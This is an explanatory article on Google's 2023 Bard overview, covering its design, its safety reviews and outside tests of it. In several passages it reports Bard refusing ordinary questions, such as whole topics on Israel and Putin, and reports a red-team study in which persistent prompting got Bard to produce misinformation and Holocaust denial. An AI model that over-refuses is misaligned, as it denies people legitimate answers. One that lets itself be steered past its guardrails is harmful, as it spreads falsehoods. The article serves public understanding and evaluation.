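# Google's "An Overview of Bard: An Early Experiment with Generative AI" (2023)

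## Bard's launch and the document Google published with it

*An Overview of Bard: An Early Experiment with Generative AI* is a seven-page explainer that Google published in spring 2023 about Bard, the chatbot it now calls Gemini. James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, wrote it for the general public. He explained how Bard produces its answers, listed ways those answers go wrong, and described how Google had applied its AI Principles, the public commitments on AI that the company first issued in 2018. The document contains no experiments or benchmark scores, so readers can't learn from it how often Bard erred or how well a given safeguard worked.

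Bard ran on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, which lets it write answers to questions. The model at launch was a small version of LaMDA, Google's family of language models for dialogue. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Google launches Bard, its answer to ChatGPT*, Google would not share many details of how Bard worked because LLMs had become valuable intellectual property.

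### From LaMDA to Bard

Google had the technology for years before it launched Bard. Manyika traced it back to 2015, when Google introduced its Neural Conversational Model, which predicted the next sentence of a conversation from the previous ones. The Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's LLMs, followed in 2017, and a chatbot that could keep up a conversation over many turns came in 2020. Google unveiled LaMDA in 2021 but kept it from the public, apart from limited demonstrations in a test app.

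After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a Google employee asked at a company meeting that December whether holding LaMDA back had been a missed opportunity. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, replied that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", as Entrepreneur relayed from a CNBC report. Gizmodo, drawing on the same report, said the executives reasoned that a chatbot's mistakes could hurt Google's brand but would do a startup little harm. Manyika also urged caution in public, telling a conference that these technologies carry "an extraordinary range of risks and challenges", as quoted by Curry (2022) in *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly*.

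Google was cautious about Bard but also in a hurry to release it. ChatGPT had reportedly set off a "code red" inside the company (Fortune, 2023). That same December, Google gave vice president Sissie Hsiao a hundred days to build Bard, according to a Wired profile cited in 9to5Google's *Gemini app gets new boss as it enters ‘chapter 2’* (2025). A hundred days from mid-December ends in late March, when Bard opened.

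Google announced Bard on February 6, 2023, a day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. *An important next step on our AI journey*, a blog post by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised access for "trusted testers" immediately and for the public within weeks. Pichai wrote that Bard would start with a small version of LaMDA because it needed much less computing power, which would let Google serve more people and collect more feedback.

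### The telescope error

One use Pichai suggested in the post was explaining the James Webb Space Telescope's discoveries to a nine-year-old. Google posted an advertisement based on the same idea on Twitter that day. According to Quartz, a user in the ad asks Bard which of the telescope's discoveries to tell a child about, and Bard's answer wrongly claims that the Webb took the very first pictures of a planet outside our solar system. The European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope had done that in 2004, according to NASA. The astrophysicist Grant Tremblay spotted the mistake, and Reuters and New Scientist reported it.

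On February 8, shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by as much as 9 percent, wiping out about $100 billion of market value. Olson (2023), in *Google's AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad*, tied the loss to Bard's wrong answer about a telescope, and the episode is mostly remembered that way. Reuters' *Alphabet shares dive after AI Bard flubs answer in ad* (2023) also reported that a company event the same day had failed to impress, that investors were already worried about Google losing ground to Microsoft, and that the stock had been rallying since the start of the year. It is unclear how much of the loss the wrong answer caused.

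A Google spokesperson said the error showed why rigorous testing mattered and pointed to the tester programme about to begin, according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine. The answer appeared in Google's own advertisement, so presumably several people at the company had read it, and it was fluent enough that none of them checked it.

In mid-February, Pichai asked some 80,000 employees to spend two to four hours each testing Bard. Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and the United Kingdom on March 21, with a waitlist. The launch-day blog post, *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023), presented Bard as an experiment that complements Google Search. Users would often get several drafts of an answer to choose from, and a "Google it" button would suggest searches for checking a response. Google capped the number of exchanges in each conversation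 to help keep it on topic.

This time Google published one of Bard's mistakes on purpose. When asked for easy indoor plants, Bard had produced a convincing list but got the ZZ plant's scientific name wrong, giving *Zamioculcas zamioculcas* instead of *Zamioculcas zamiifolia*. Hsiao and Collins printed the answer with the correction underneath. They also disclosed that Bard had supplied an outline and some edits for the post, and had proposed an ending that reminded readers to drink water and eat their vegetables.

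### Who signed which version, and when

Several texts about Bard carry overlapping names, and it is easy to credit the wrong person with the wrong one.

| Text | Date | Signed by |
|---|---|---|
| Launch-day blog post | March 21, 2023 | Sissie Hsiao and Eli Collins |
| Launch text of the overview | Spring 2023, exact day unknown | James Manyika |
| Google's Korean translation of the launch text | April 2023 | James Manyika |
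| October 2023 revision | October 19, 2023 | James Manyika and Sissie Hsiao |
| Gemini app overview | July 25, 2024 | James Manyika and Sissie Hsiao |

The only readable copy of the launch text is an undated repost, so the original date must be inferred. In the closing paragraphs, Manyika describes opening Bard up as currently under way, which fits March 21 or shortly after. The Korean translation, which has the same title, shows that the text appeared no later than April. March 21 is the natural guess, but nothing confirms it.

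Manyika came to Google from the consultancy McKinsey, where he chaired the research arm, the McKinsey Global Institute. According to McKinsey's *James Manyika*, as of January 2022 he held the new post of senior vice president for technology and society and reported directly to Alphabet's chief executive. The Korean translation still gives that title. Google later added research to his title, and Stanford HAI's *James Manyika* describes him as overseeing Google Research, the company's main computer-science research organisation.

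Hsiao joined Google in 2006, worked on Search, Docs, Analytics and advertising, and took over Google Assistant, the company's voice assistant, in 2021. By Google's developer conference in May 2023, she was running both Assistant and Bard, according to Google's *Headshots & Bios*. Josh Woodward of Google Labs replaced her as head of the chatbot in April 2025, according to Semafor's *Google Gemini is shaking up its AI leadership ranks*. Collins, who signed the blog post with Hsiao, was a vice president of research.

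The public explanation of Bard first appeared under the name of the executive responsible for technology's effects on society, and the head of the product added her name about half a year later. This is weak evidence of who drafted the explanation, since signatures on corporate documents mainly show who endorsed them.

### Predicting the next word

Manyika's example of how an LLM works is a sandwich. After the words "peanut butter and", the word "jelly" is much likelier to come next than "shoelace". An LLM assigns a probability to every word it might produce, selects one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation with the longer text until the answer is complete. (Strictly, the units are often fragments of words.)

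If the program always selected the likeliest word, the same prompt would give the same answer every time, and rather dull answers at that. Hsiao and Collins wrote that Google therefore built in "some flexibility". The general name for this is sampling: the program draws the next word at random, with likelier words coming up more often. Engineers commonly control the draw with a setting called temperature, written $T$. They raise each probability $p_i$ to the power $1/T$ and rescale the results so that they add up to one:

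$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

The numbers below are invented for illustration, as if only four words could follow "peanut butter and". They are not measurements of Bard.

| Next word | $T = 1$ (probabilities unchanged) | $T = 0.5$ (more predictable) | $T = 2$ (more varied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| jelly | 80% | 96.9% | 58.3% |
| jam | 12% | 2.2% | 22.6% |
| honey | 7.99% | 1.0% | 18.4% |
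| shoelace | 0.01% | almost 0% | 0.65% |

At $T = 1$, two runs of the same prompt pick the same word about 66 percent of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.12^2 + 0.0799^2 \approx 0.66$). The chance that they agree on ten choices as open as this one is $0.66^{10}$, or under 2 percent. Real sentences also contain many near-certain words, so the runs diverge more slowly than that, but they do diverge over a few paragraphs. This is how Bard could offer several drafts of one answer. Raising the temperature adds variety but also makes poor word choices more likely. As the last column shows, doubling it makes "shoelace" 65 times more likely.

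Choosing among plausible continuations becomes a problem when one of them is false. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that for the ZZ plant the model follows "Zamioculcas" with the correct "zamiifolia" 60 percent of the time and a repeated "zamioculcas" 30 percent of the time. About three answers in ten will then contain the mistake, written as confidently as the correct ones. The repetition is plausible because doubled scientific names, such as *Bison bison*, are common for animals, though the rules for naming plants forbid them. Lowering the temperature helps only when the true word is also the most likely one. If the training text is thin or wrong on a subject, the top choice can be false, and a program that always takes the top choice will then be wrong every time.

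### Training, and where false answers come from

The probabilities come from training, which happens in stages. In pre-training, engineers have the model predict each next word in an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers slightly whenever the prediction is off. LaMDA was pre-trained on 1.56 trillion words. Willison, a programmer who writes about LLMs, quoted Google's LaMDA paper as saying that half of this text was dialogue from public forums and the rest was web pages, English Wikipedia and sites about programming. A model at this stage can continue almost any text, whether a recipe or an insult, but it has no particular tendency to be helpful.

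Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples chosen for a particular task. For LaMDA, people labelled responses for whether they made sense, were interesting and were safe, and Google fine-tuned the model on those labelled responses.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate answers that the model has written, and engineers then adjust the model to make answers like the highly rated ones more probable. Usually they first train a second model to predict the ratings, because people couldn't rate enough answers by hand. Google used RLHF on Bard, as SecurityInfoWatch noted. Unlike temperature, which only affects how the program draws from the probabilities, RLHF changes the probabilities themselves. But a rater who doesn't know the ZZ plant's Latin name may well give a high rating to an answer that gets it wrong, which pushes the model toward such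 answers. Willison suspected that the quality of this later training explained more of the difference between chatbots than the size of their models did, and thought Bard's had "a long way to go".

On its first day, Bard produced a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact. When a user asked where its training data came from, Bard's answer listed Google's internal data, including Gmail. This alarmed people, and Google denied it the same day. Willison believed the denial, partly because private email in the training data could resurface in a stranger's conversation, a risk Google had every reason to avoid. He also explained that an LLM processes a question about itself the same way as any other question. After the phrase "Google's internal data", "Gmail" is a likely continuation, whether or not it is true. The answer wasn't a lie, since the model had no motive to deceive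 anyone. Bard could also consult Google's search results, which should have helped with this question but evidently didn't.

The word "hallucination" does not appear in the surviving launch text. Hsiao and Collins did not use it either, writing instead of "inaccurate, misleading or false information" that LLMs present confidently. Pichai was more willing to use the term. In an April 2023 television interview excerpted by Murray (2023), he said that all models have the problem and that no one in the field had yet solved it. Asked whether it could be solved, he called that "a matter of intense debate".

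## How the launch text said Bard worked and was kept safe

Training could not stop Bard from writing false or harmful answers, so Google also screened the answers before users saw them. According to Manyika, Bard drafts several responses based on the prompt and the conversation so far, and checks each one against "predetermined safety parameters". It then ranks the passing drafts by quality and shows the user one or more of the best. Manyika called the checks "technical guardrails", but did not list the parameters or say how Google measured quality.

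Thoppilan, De Freitas and other Google researchers had published a much fuller account of a similar process a year earlier in *LaMDA* (2022), which explained how the research version of LaMDA wrote, filtered and ranked its replies. That paper is the best guide to what Manyika's few sentences probably meant, although Google did not state that Bard used the same settings, and the researchers called their system "just a recipe" for later products.

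### How LaMDA filtered and ranked its drafts

Before fine-tuning, LaMDA generated 16 candidate replies to each message, choosing each word fragment from the 40 most likely. The engineers trained the fine-tuned model to grade replies as well, using replies that people had labelled. When they added a word such as "unsafe" after a new reply, the model predicted the rating a person would give. This took little extra computing because the model had already processed the reply.

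The safety labels came from crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online, who held about 8,000 conversations with LaMDA. Some chatted naturally, some raised sensitive topics, and some tried to provoke it into breaking the rules. Other crowdworkers judged each reply against a list of safety objectives that Google had derived from its AI Principles. A reply counted as safe only if at least two of three people cleared it on every objective. LaMDA then discarded any draft whose predicted safety fell below a threshold.

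It ranked the remaining drafts on three qualities. A sensible reply makes sense and doesn't contradict anything said earlier. A specific reply fits this conversation in particular: answering "I love Eurovision" with "Me too" fails, because "Me too" would fit almost anywhere. An interesting reply is one likely to catch someone's attention, or one that is witty or insightful. LaMDA estimated the probability $P$ that people would give a draft each label, and combined them like this:

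$$\text{score} = 3 \times P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

Thoppilan and colleagues gave sensibleness triple weight simply because that worked well in their tests. They couldn't use it as the only criterion, because a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scores 70 percent on sensibleness.

Suppose a user asks for a houseplant that is hard to kill, the model writes three drafts, and the safety threshold is 0.80. The drafts, threshold and scores are invented.

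| Draft | Safe | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Try a ZZ plant, *Zamioculcas zamioculcas*. It can go weeks without water." | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 4.15 |
| B: "Lots of plants are easy to look after." | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 3.21 |
| C: "Try a ZZ plant. Its leaves are nice in a salad, too." | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.90 | Discarded |

ZZ plant leaves irritate the mouth and stomach, so draft C fails the safety check. Without that check, it would have ranked first with a score of 4.25, because the ranking formula has no term for safety. The user sees draft A, perhaps with B as an alternative. A stricter threshold of 0.985 would also reject draft A, leaving only the useless draft B.

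The triple weight on sensibleness can make a lively but muddled draft lose to a more sensible one. A fourth draft that scored 0.50 for sensible and 0.95 for each of the other two would beat draft A by 2.40 to 2.25 with equal weights, but lose by 3.40 to 4.15 with LaMDA's weights.

Draft A ranks first even though it contains the wrong Latin name, the same mistake Google printed in its launch post. The formula doesn't measure truth, so a false statement can still score well for being sensible and specific, and a surprising one may gain points for being interesting. If Bard's ranking worked like LaMDA's, it could rate a response as higher quality without that response being more accurate.

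### What "grounded" meant

LaMDA dealt with false statements separately. After writing a reply, the model could send queries to a search system, a calculator and a translator, then rewrite the reply using the results. In one conversation about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, LaMDA first wrote that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró. This is very unlikely, because by the researchers' dates Miró's career ended before Gascoigne's first solo exhibition. LaMDA searched for the two names together, found nothing to support the claim, and replaced it with a remark about her practice of Japanese flower arrangement, with a link to the source.

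The researchers called a reply grounded if a known source supported its factual claims. For the largest LaMDA model with these tools, 73.2 percent of the replies that made factual claims were grounded. The researchers warned that a grounded reply can still be false, since the source may be wrong.

Manyika, like Hsiao and Collins, described Bard as "grounded in Google's understanding of quality information". MIT Technology Review, in a launch report that SecurityInfoWatch republished, wrote that Bard did not look up search results and that the model itself generated everything it returned. Anyone who had read the LaMDA paper could reasonably have concluded from the word "grounded" that Bard did look things up.

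Other reports seem to conflict with this. The World Economic Forum's *Google just revealed its long-awaited ChatGPT rival* (2023) reported that Google had promised in February that Bard would draw on information from the web. Smithsonian Magazine, citing the New York Times, wrote that Bard used more up-to-date web information than ChatGPT. Newer training data could explain that without any live search, so the reports may be compatible. It remains uncertain whether Bard could consult search results at launch. If it couldn't, its false answer about Gmail is less surprising.

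Google's *Generative AI FAQs* (May 2023) defined grounding much more loosely, as linking the abstract concepts in a model to things in the real world. The FAQs gave training the model on real-world data as one way to do this. By that definition, practically every LLM is grounded, even one whose answers are never checked against facts. The phrase in the launch text may have been true in this sense, but most readers would have taken it to mean more.

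### What happened to flagged answers

When a user flagged an answer, trained reviewers judged whether it was low-quality, inaccurate or harmful. Trained evaluators then wrote better answers that followed Google's policies, and Google used these as new fine-tuning data. Google also used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings.

Ratings alone can't correct an error that appears in every draft, because they only show which of the model's own answers people prefer. If every draft gets the ZZ plant's name wrong, an evaluator can correct it by looking up the name and writing a new answer.

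There was some evidence that a small amount of human correction can have a large effect. Thoppilan and colleagues improved LaMDA's safety and quality with labelled examples that amounted to less than 0.001 percent of its pre-training data. Making the model larger without this fine-tuning improved safety only slightly. But they wrote the safety objectives for American society, and people aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented among the crowdworkers, so the labels could not reflect everyone's idea of a harmful answer.

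Bard's feedback loop also depended on someone noticing the mistake. According to Google, thousands of testers had tried Bard and given feedback before the public launch. They would readily have flagged an insult, but wrong dates and Latin names are easy to miss when they look plausible. A correction helps only later users, because the person who asked the question has already read the bad answer.

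### Limits built into the product

Several of Bard's visible features were meant to limit the damage from a bad answer. Jack Krawczyk, a senior product director, told MIT Technology Review that a single answer gives a "sense of authoritativeness", which Google hoped to weaken by showing several drafts. He demonstrated the "Google it" button with an invitation to his child's birthday party. Bard had filled in a street address for the venue, and Krawczyk, who didn't know the name of the street, used the button to check the address and found it was correct.

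The button helps only if people press it, and they have the least reason to do so when an answer looks right. At a company meeting that Fortune (2023) reported in early March, a Google employee had asked why search should be the first big use for models that are bad at keeping to facts. Krawczyk replied that "Bard is not search" and called it a creative companion, but he admitted that Google couldn't stop people from using it as a search engine.

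Google kept conversations short because LLMs are more likely to go wrong in long ones. Many of the strangest answers from Microsoft's Bing chatbot had come at the end of long exchanges. Google wouldn't tell MIT Technology Review what Bard's length limit was, only that it would start low and change with feedback. Users had to be at least 18.

Bard would not discuss some subjects. In a demonstration, it refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail or to describe the signs of cancer. Google could base such refusals on the prompt as well as the drafts. According to Google's FAQs, its tools intercept possible violations in either, but no automated system catches all of them.

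Manyika also wrote that Bard would cite any web page it quoted at length. The promise didn't cover answers in Bard's own words, even if they drew heavily on one website, so it would be consistent with Search Engine Land's finding that Bard "rarely cites sources". An anonymous Google employee, whom Smithsonian Magazine quoted from Vox, said that Bard would sometimes "just copy text verbatim". That would break the promise only if the copied passages were long and had no citation, and the employee gave no details on either point.

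### Applying the AI Principles

Google's AI Principles of 2018, which the company revised in 2025, set seven objectives. As reprinted in Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023), they ask that AI benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and be available for uses that fit the principles. Google also promised not to pursue four kinds of application:

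- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons whose main purpose is to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose conflicts with international law and human rights

The promise about overall harm leaves Google considerable discretion. Where there is a material risk of harm, Google may still go ahead if it believes that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". Someone at the company has to make that judgement, and two careful people could easily disagree about whether a chatbot meets the standard.

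Manyika put social benefit first. His argument was mostly about publishers. He said Bard needs a healthy supply of web content, so Google would work with the people who create it and look for ways the technology could help them. This covers a rather small part of how a chatbot might help or harm society. He did not weigh Bard's overall benefits against its risks, which the principle requires.

Manyika described a red team, employees who deliberately try to make a system fail. The team's product experts and social scientists probed Bard for errors, unfairness and potential harm, and Google used what they found to improve it. He named none of the faults they found. Google later gave one example of a change that testing led to. It restricted how Bard could refer to itself after testers looked for situations in which people might mistake Bard for a human.

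Red-teaming can reveal faults but cannot prove that none remain. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledged that most of the people who attacked LaMDA found common problems and missed rarer ones. Manyika also mentioned that users could send feedback from within Bard and that Google had followed its privacy design principles.

Finally, he wrote that LaMDA had been through "multiple AI Principles reviews". The year before, when Google rejected the engineer Blake Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient, it put the number at 11 "distinct AI principles reviews", according to ABC7 News' *No, Google's AI is not sentient*. All 11 took place before Google began building Bard, so they couldn't have covered Bard itself.

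### The risk evaluation of Bard

A review of Bard itself went badly, according to Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (April 2023), which drew on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. One employee who tested Bard before launch asked how to land a plane and regularly got advice that would have led to a crash. Another reported scuba-diving answers that could have killed someone. In February, an employee posted a message calling Bard "worse than useless" and asking the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

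Google had already proposed a "green lane" in January to shorten its assessments of potential harm, according to a New York Times report relayed by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). Jen Gennai led the responsible innovation group, which was in charge of upholding the AI Principles, whose seven objectives include avoiding unfair bias. Bloomberg reported that she told the group at a December 2022 meeting that products would still need a score of 100 percent for child safety, but that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough on fairness.

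In March, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation that found Bard could cause harm and wasn't ready. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled them. Sources told The New York Times that two reviewers had recommended blocking the launch, and that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Communications Today reprinted the Times report as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*.

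Gennai disputed this, telling Bloomberg that the decision wasn't hers alone. She said she added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved "a limited experimental launch" with further pre-training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers. She told the Times she had corrected inaccurate assumptions in the evaluation. She also said that, because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead. Brian Gabriel, a Google spokesman, told Bloomberg that responsible AI remained a top priority and that Google was still investing in the teams that apply the principles. Some employees agreed that the checks had been sufficient and thought Bard was safer than its competitors.

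It is hard to judge whether Gennai's edits weakened or strengthened the evaluation, because neither report printed the two versions. But her replies do not contradict the main point, that the reviewers thought Bard wasn't ready and more senior people launched it anyway. The principles allowed this, since they call for weighing benefits against risks and do not give reviewers a veto. Still, Manyika told readers that LaMDA had been through multiple reviews without mentioning that Bard's reviewers had advised against releasing it.

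Gennai's reason for leaving the reviewers out of the decision was that Bard was an "experiment." In *Our responsible approach to building guardrails for generative AI*, Google explains that it uses the label because products built on LLMs can get things wrong, especially about breaking news. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders expected the public to forgive a product's faults if the company called it an experiment. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's ethical AI team until the company pushed her out in 2021, told MIT Technology Review that the label was "a PR trick" for reaching millions of people while avoiding accountability. The launch's limits, including the waitlist, the restriction to two countries and the short conversations, reduced how many people would see a dangerous answer about scuba diving, but they didn't make the answer any safer to follow.

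## The limitations Google admitted and what tests of Bard found

Google asked people to expect faults by calling Bard an experiment, and Manyika listed five kinds of fault. Bard could give inaccurate or biased answers, and it could write as if it had feelings. Its guardrails could block a harmless prompt or let a bad answer through, and determined users could get around them. Manyika explained the causes of most of these faults but gave no figures.

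Outside researchers tested Bard in 2023 and produced some figures, but Google kept changing it during that time. In May, Google replaced Bard's underlying model, LaMDA, with the newer PaLM 2, so only the earliest tests were of the version Manyika had described.

### Accuracy

Manyika traced false answers to next-word prediction. Google had seen Bard suggest a book that doesn't exist and describe its own training incorrectly, as it did in the Gmail answer. He wrote that an LLM also answers a mathematical word problem by prediction, based on other problems it has learned from, and not through "advanced reasoning or computations".

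If that is right, a model should do much better on published problems than on new ones. Plevris, Papazafeiropoulos and Jiménez Rios (2023), in *Chatbots put to the test in math and logic problems*, tested chatbots on both kinds in May 2023. They used 15 original problems that nobody could find online, at least in the same words, and 15 published ones, most of which had solutions online. They gave each problem to two versions of ChatGPT three times and marked the three drafts that Bard automatically offered, which made 45 answers per chatbot in each set.

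| Chatbot | Correct on original problems | Correct on published problems |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 24 (53.3%) | 19 (42.2%) |
| ChatGPT-4 | 36 (80.0%) | 28 (62.2%) |
| Bard | 18 (40.0%) | 36 (80.0%) |

Bard came last on the original problems and first on the published ones, even though the published set was probably harder, since both versions of ChatGPT did worse on it. In one published riddle, 1.5 hens lay 1.5 eggs in 1.5 days, and the solver must find how many eggs one hen lays in a day. All three of Bard's drafts gave the correct answer, two-thirds of an egg, while both versions of ChatGPT failed every time. But two of Bard's three drafts were wrong on a simple published problem about three people's marbles.

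Plevris and colleagues thought Bard probably did well on the published problems because it had internet access, which the ChatGPT versions lacked. The Reuters Institute, which studies journalism, also described Bard as able to retrieve information from the web in real time. Newer data could have had a similar effect, since ChatGPT's training data ended in September 2021. Either way, Bard's 40 percent on the original problems better indicates what it could solve without a published answer. The result fits Manyika's warning but doesn't prove it, because a program that reasoned badly might get the same score.

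For seven of the 15 original problems, all three of Bard's drafts were wrong, so a user could not have found the right answer by reading them all. For every published problem, at least one draft was correct, but the user would still have had to recognise it. That was difficult because wrong solutions were often long, detailed and professional in tone, and the chatbots rarely said they did not know an answer.

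Whether Bard was more accurate than ChatGPT depended on the subject. *An evaluation of ChatGPT and Bard (Gemini)* scored both on eight questions like those that curators of biological databases face. Bard got 13 of 24 points and ChatGPT got 5. *ChatGPT v Bard v Bing v Claude 2 v Aria v human-expert* (Lozić and Štular, 2023) marked short essays by the chatbots on the early medieval migrations of the Slavs, statement by statement. Bard produced about as much correct material as ChatGPT but almost twice as much incorrect material.

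### Bias

An LLM learns from text that contains stereotypes and one-sided views, and it can repeat them when it predicts a plausible answer. Manyika also mentioned "data voids", subjects with too little reliable information for a model to learn from.

In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) looked for stereotypes that have consequences for patients. Four physicians wrote nine questions based on debunked medical beliefs about race. Between May and August 2023, the researchers asked Bard, ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Anthropic's chatbot Claude each question five times. Two physicians reviewed all 45 answers from each chatbot, and a third settled disagreements.

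All four chatbots repeated some of the debunked claims. Bard, like the others, described nonexistent differences in thickness between Black and white skin. The chatbots gave race-based answers about lung capacity when the question mentioned a Black man or woman, but not when it left race out. Bard correctly reported no difference in pain thresholds, but added an unsupported claim that some Black patients may under-report pain because they see it as weakness. It also correctly rejected the idea that white people have larger brains.

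This pattern is roughly what we would expect from Manyika's explanation. Omiye and colleagues suggested that the models had learned from outdated medical material, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback may have corrected the more notorious falsehoods. A rater is much more likely to object to a claim about brain size than to an old formula for lung function. The researchers treated any harmful answer as notable, as a red team does, and used questions designed to bring out false beliefs. The study therefore can't show how often Bard made such claims in ordinary medical conversations.

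One of Lozić and Štular's essay questions, about the Alpine Slavs, was close to a data void because nearly all the scholarship on them was either offline and more than fifty years old or in a single article from 2022. All of ChatGPT-4's incorrect statements were in its answer to this question. But Lozić and Štular wrote the 2022 article themselves, so the test partly measured whether a chatbot agreed with the people marking its answers.

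Google wanted Bard to draw on a range of viewpoints to avoid one-sided answers. This can go wrong when a question doesn't have two respectable sides. Tom's Hardware's *Google's AI Bots Tout 'Benefits' of Genocide, Slavery, Fascism, Other Evils* reports that when Bard was asked whether slavery was beneficial, it said there was "no easy answer" and listed pros and cons. Microsoft's Bing Chat, given a question on the same subject, answered that slavery benefited only the slave owners.

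*Stochastic lies*, an audit from October 2023, found a similar problem, though Bard otherwise did well. The researchers tested Bard, Bing Chat and another chatbot, Perplexity, on 28 prompts linked to common Russian disinformation about the war in Ukraine, running each prompt four times on each chatbot. Bard's answers fully agreed with the experts' in 73 percent of cases, compared with 64 percent for Perplexity and 56 percent for Bing Chat. But Bard answered that it was not impossible that Ukraine had committed genocide in the Donbas and that this could be a subject of debate, while the other two chatbots firmly rejected the claim.

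Some of the disagreements in that audit may not have been errors. For Russian military deaths, the experts accepted anything from 120,000 to 240,000, and the researchers acknowledged there was no consensus. The genocide answer is harder to excuse. To offer several viewpoints safely, Google needed a way to decide which questions were open to debate, and Manyika did not describe one.

### Persona

According to Manyika, Bard can seem to have opinions or emotions because it learned from text in which people express theirs. On the public forums LaMDA was trained on, people who answer a question about a band have often been listening to it.

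Bard wrote such a reply to a reviewer for Fortune (2023) about the British band Wet Leg. It falsely claimed, "I've been listening to their debut album a lot lately", then added that it really enjoyed the album and named two favourite songs. This single anecdote doesn't show how often Bard wrote this way.

Google responded with guidelines on how Bard could present itself and fine-tuning towards "objective, neutral responses". Bard would lose nothing useful if it stopped claiming to enjoy albums, but its answer about slavery was bad because it was neutral. A rater who rewards neutrality everywhere could stop the claims about albums but make answers like the one about slavery worse.

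### False positives and false negatives

Manyika wrote that Bard's technical guardrails could fail through false positives, in which Bard misreads a reasonable prompt as inappropriate and refuses it, and false negatives, in which it gives an inappropriate answer.

Even a good filter can refuse many harmless prompts, because most prompts are harmless. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 of every 100,000 prompts are harmful, and that a filter catches 99 percent of those but wrongly refuses 1 percent of the rest. It will stop 99 harmful prompts and 999 harmless ones, so about nine in ten refusals will be mistakes. Google did not publish either error rate for Bard, so readers cannot do the same calculation for it.

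A small change of wording could determine whether Bard answered a question. Omiye and colleagues found that it answered when they asked how to "estimate" a standard measure of kidney function but not when they asked how to "calculate" it.

Bard refused political questions much more broadly. For *The silence of the LLMs*, a study first circulated in 2023, Urman and Makhortykh (2025) asked ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Bard political questions in English, Russian and Ukrainian. Bard consistently refused to answer Russian-language questions about Vladimir Putin, even when Google Search could find the information. Its refusals generally matched censorship guidelines that, according to leaks related to the Russian search company Yandex, came from the Russian authorities.

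The match does not show that Google was following those guidelines, since a cautious filter on Russian politics could block many of the same subjects. Either way, Russian speakers who asked about Putin got no answer. Urman and Makhortykh also found that Bard was more likely than the other chatbots to make false claims about opponents of the Russian regime, such as Alexei Navalny and Volodymyr Zelensky. Making every guardrail stricter or looser would not have fixed both the missing answers about Putin and the false claims about his opponents.

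After the Hamas attacks of October 7, 2023, Bard stopped answering questions about Israel and Palestine. VentureBeat reported that it would not answer "where is Israel?" Peli Greitzer, the literary theorist who noticed this, called the refusal a bold choice but "probably better than the alternative".

A filter that judged each prompt separately probably wouldn't have mistaken that question for an inappropriate one. More likely, Google had blocked the whole topic. If so, the refusal was a policy decision, which Manyika's description of false positives as misread prompts doesn't really cover. Google would have to lift the block to change it, because better training would only reduce misreadings.

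### Adversarial prompting

The fifth limitation was Bard's vulnerability to people who tried to defeat its protections. Manyika expected users to find complex new ways to do this and wrote that Google would learn from their attempts. He didn't explain why Bard was vulnerable, but one cause may be that the people who attacked LaMDA for Google had mostly found common problems. A filter trained on familiar attacks will probably be weaker against unfamiliar ones.

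The best-known test, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Misinformation on Bard, Google's new AI chat* (2023), appeared about two weeks after Bard opened to the public. Researchers at the nonprofit drew up 100 false and potentially harmful narratives on nine themes and spent up to 15 minutes on each, trying to get Bard to produce text promoting it. They recorded a fail if Bard produced the false content without a disclaimer, a mixed result if it added one, and a pass if it never produced the content.

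Bard failed on 78 narratives, had mixed results on 18 and passed on 4.

| Theme | Narratives tested | Bard promoted the narrative without a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Climate | 10 | 10 |
| Conspiracy theories | 20 | 19 |
| Antisemitism | 10 | 8 |
| Covid-19 | 10 | 8 |
| Ukraine | 10 | 8 |
| LGBTQ+ hate | 10 | 8 |
| Sexism | 10 | 7 |
| Racism | 10 | 5 |
| Vaccines | 10 | 5 |

Bard also invented evidence in some cases. One answer was a 227-word monologue that denied the Holocaust and claimed that a photograph of a starving girl in a concentration camp showed a paid actress.

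The 78 percent is the share of narratives on which a persistent person could get past Bard's guardrails within 15 minutes, not the share of Bard's answers that were false. Prakash (2023), in *With the right prompts Google’s Bard can easily jump its guardrails*, described the 96 fails and mixed results as 96 of "100 tries", but the researchers could make several attempts at each narrative. When they asked simple questions about the same subjects, Bard usually refused or disagreed. The guardrails therefore offered some protection, but not much against someone willing to spend 15 minutes trying to get propaganda.

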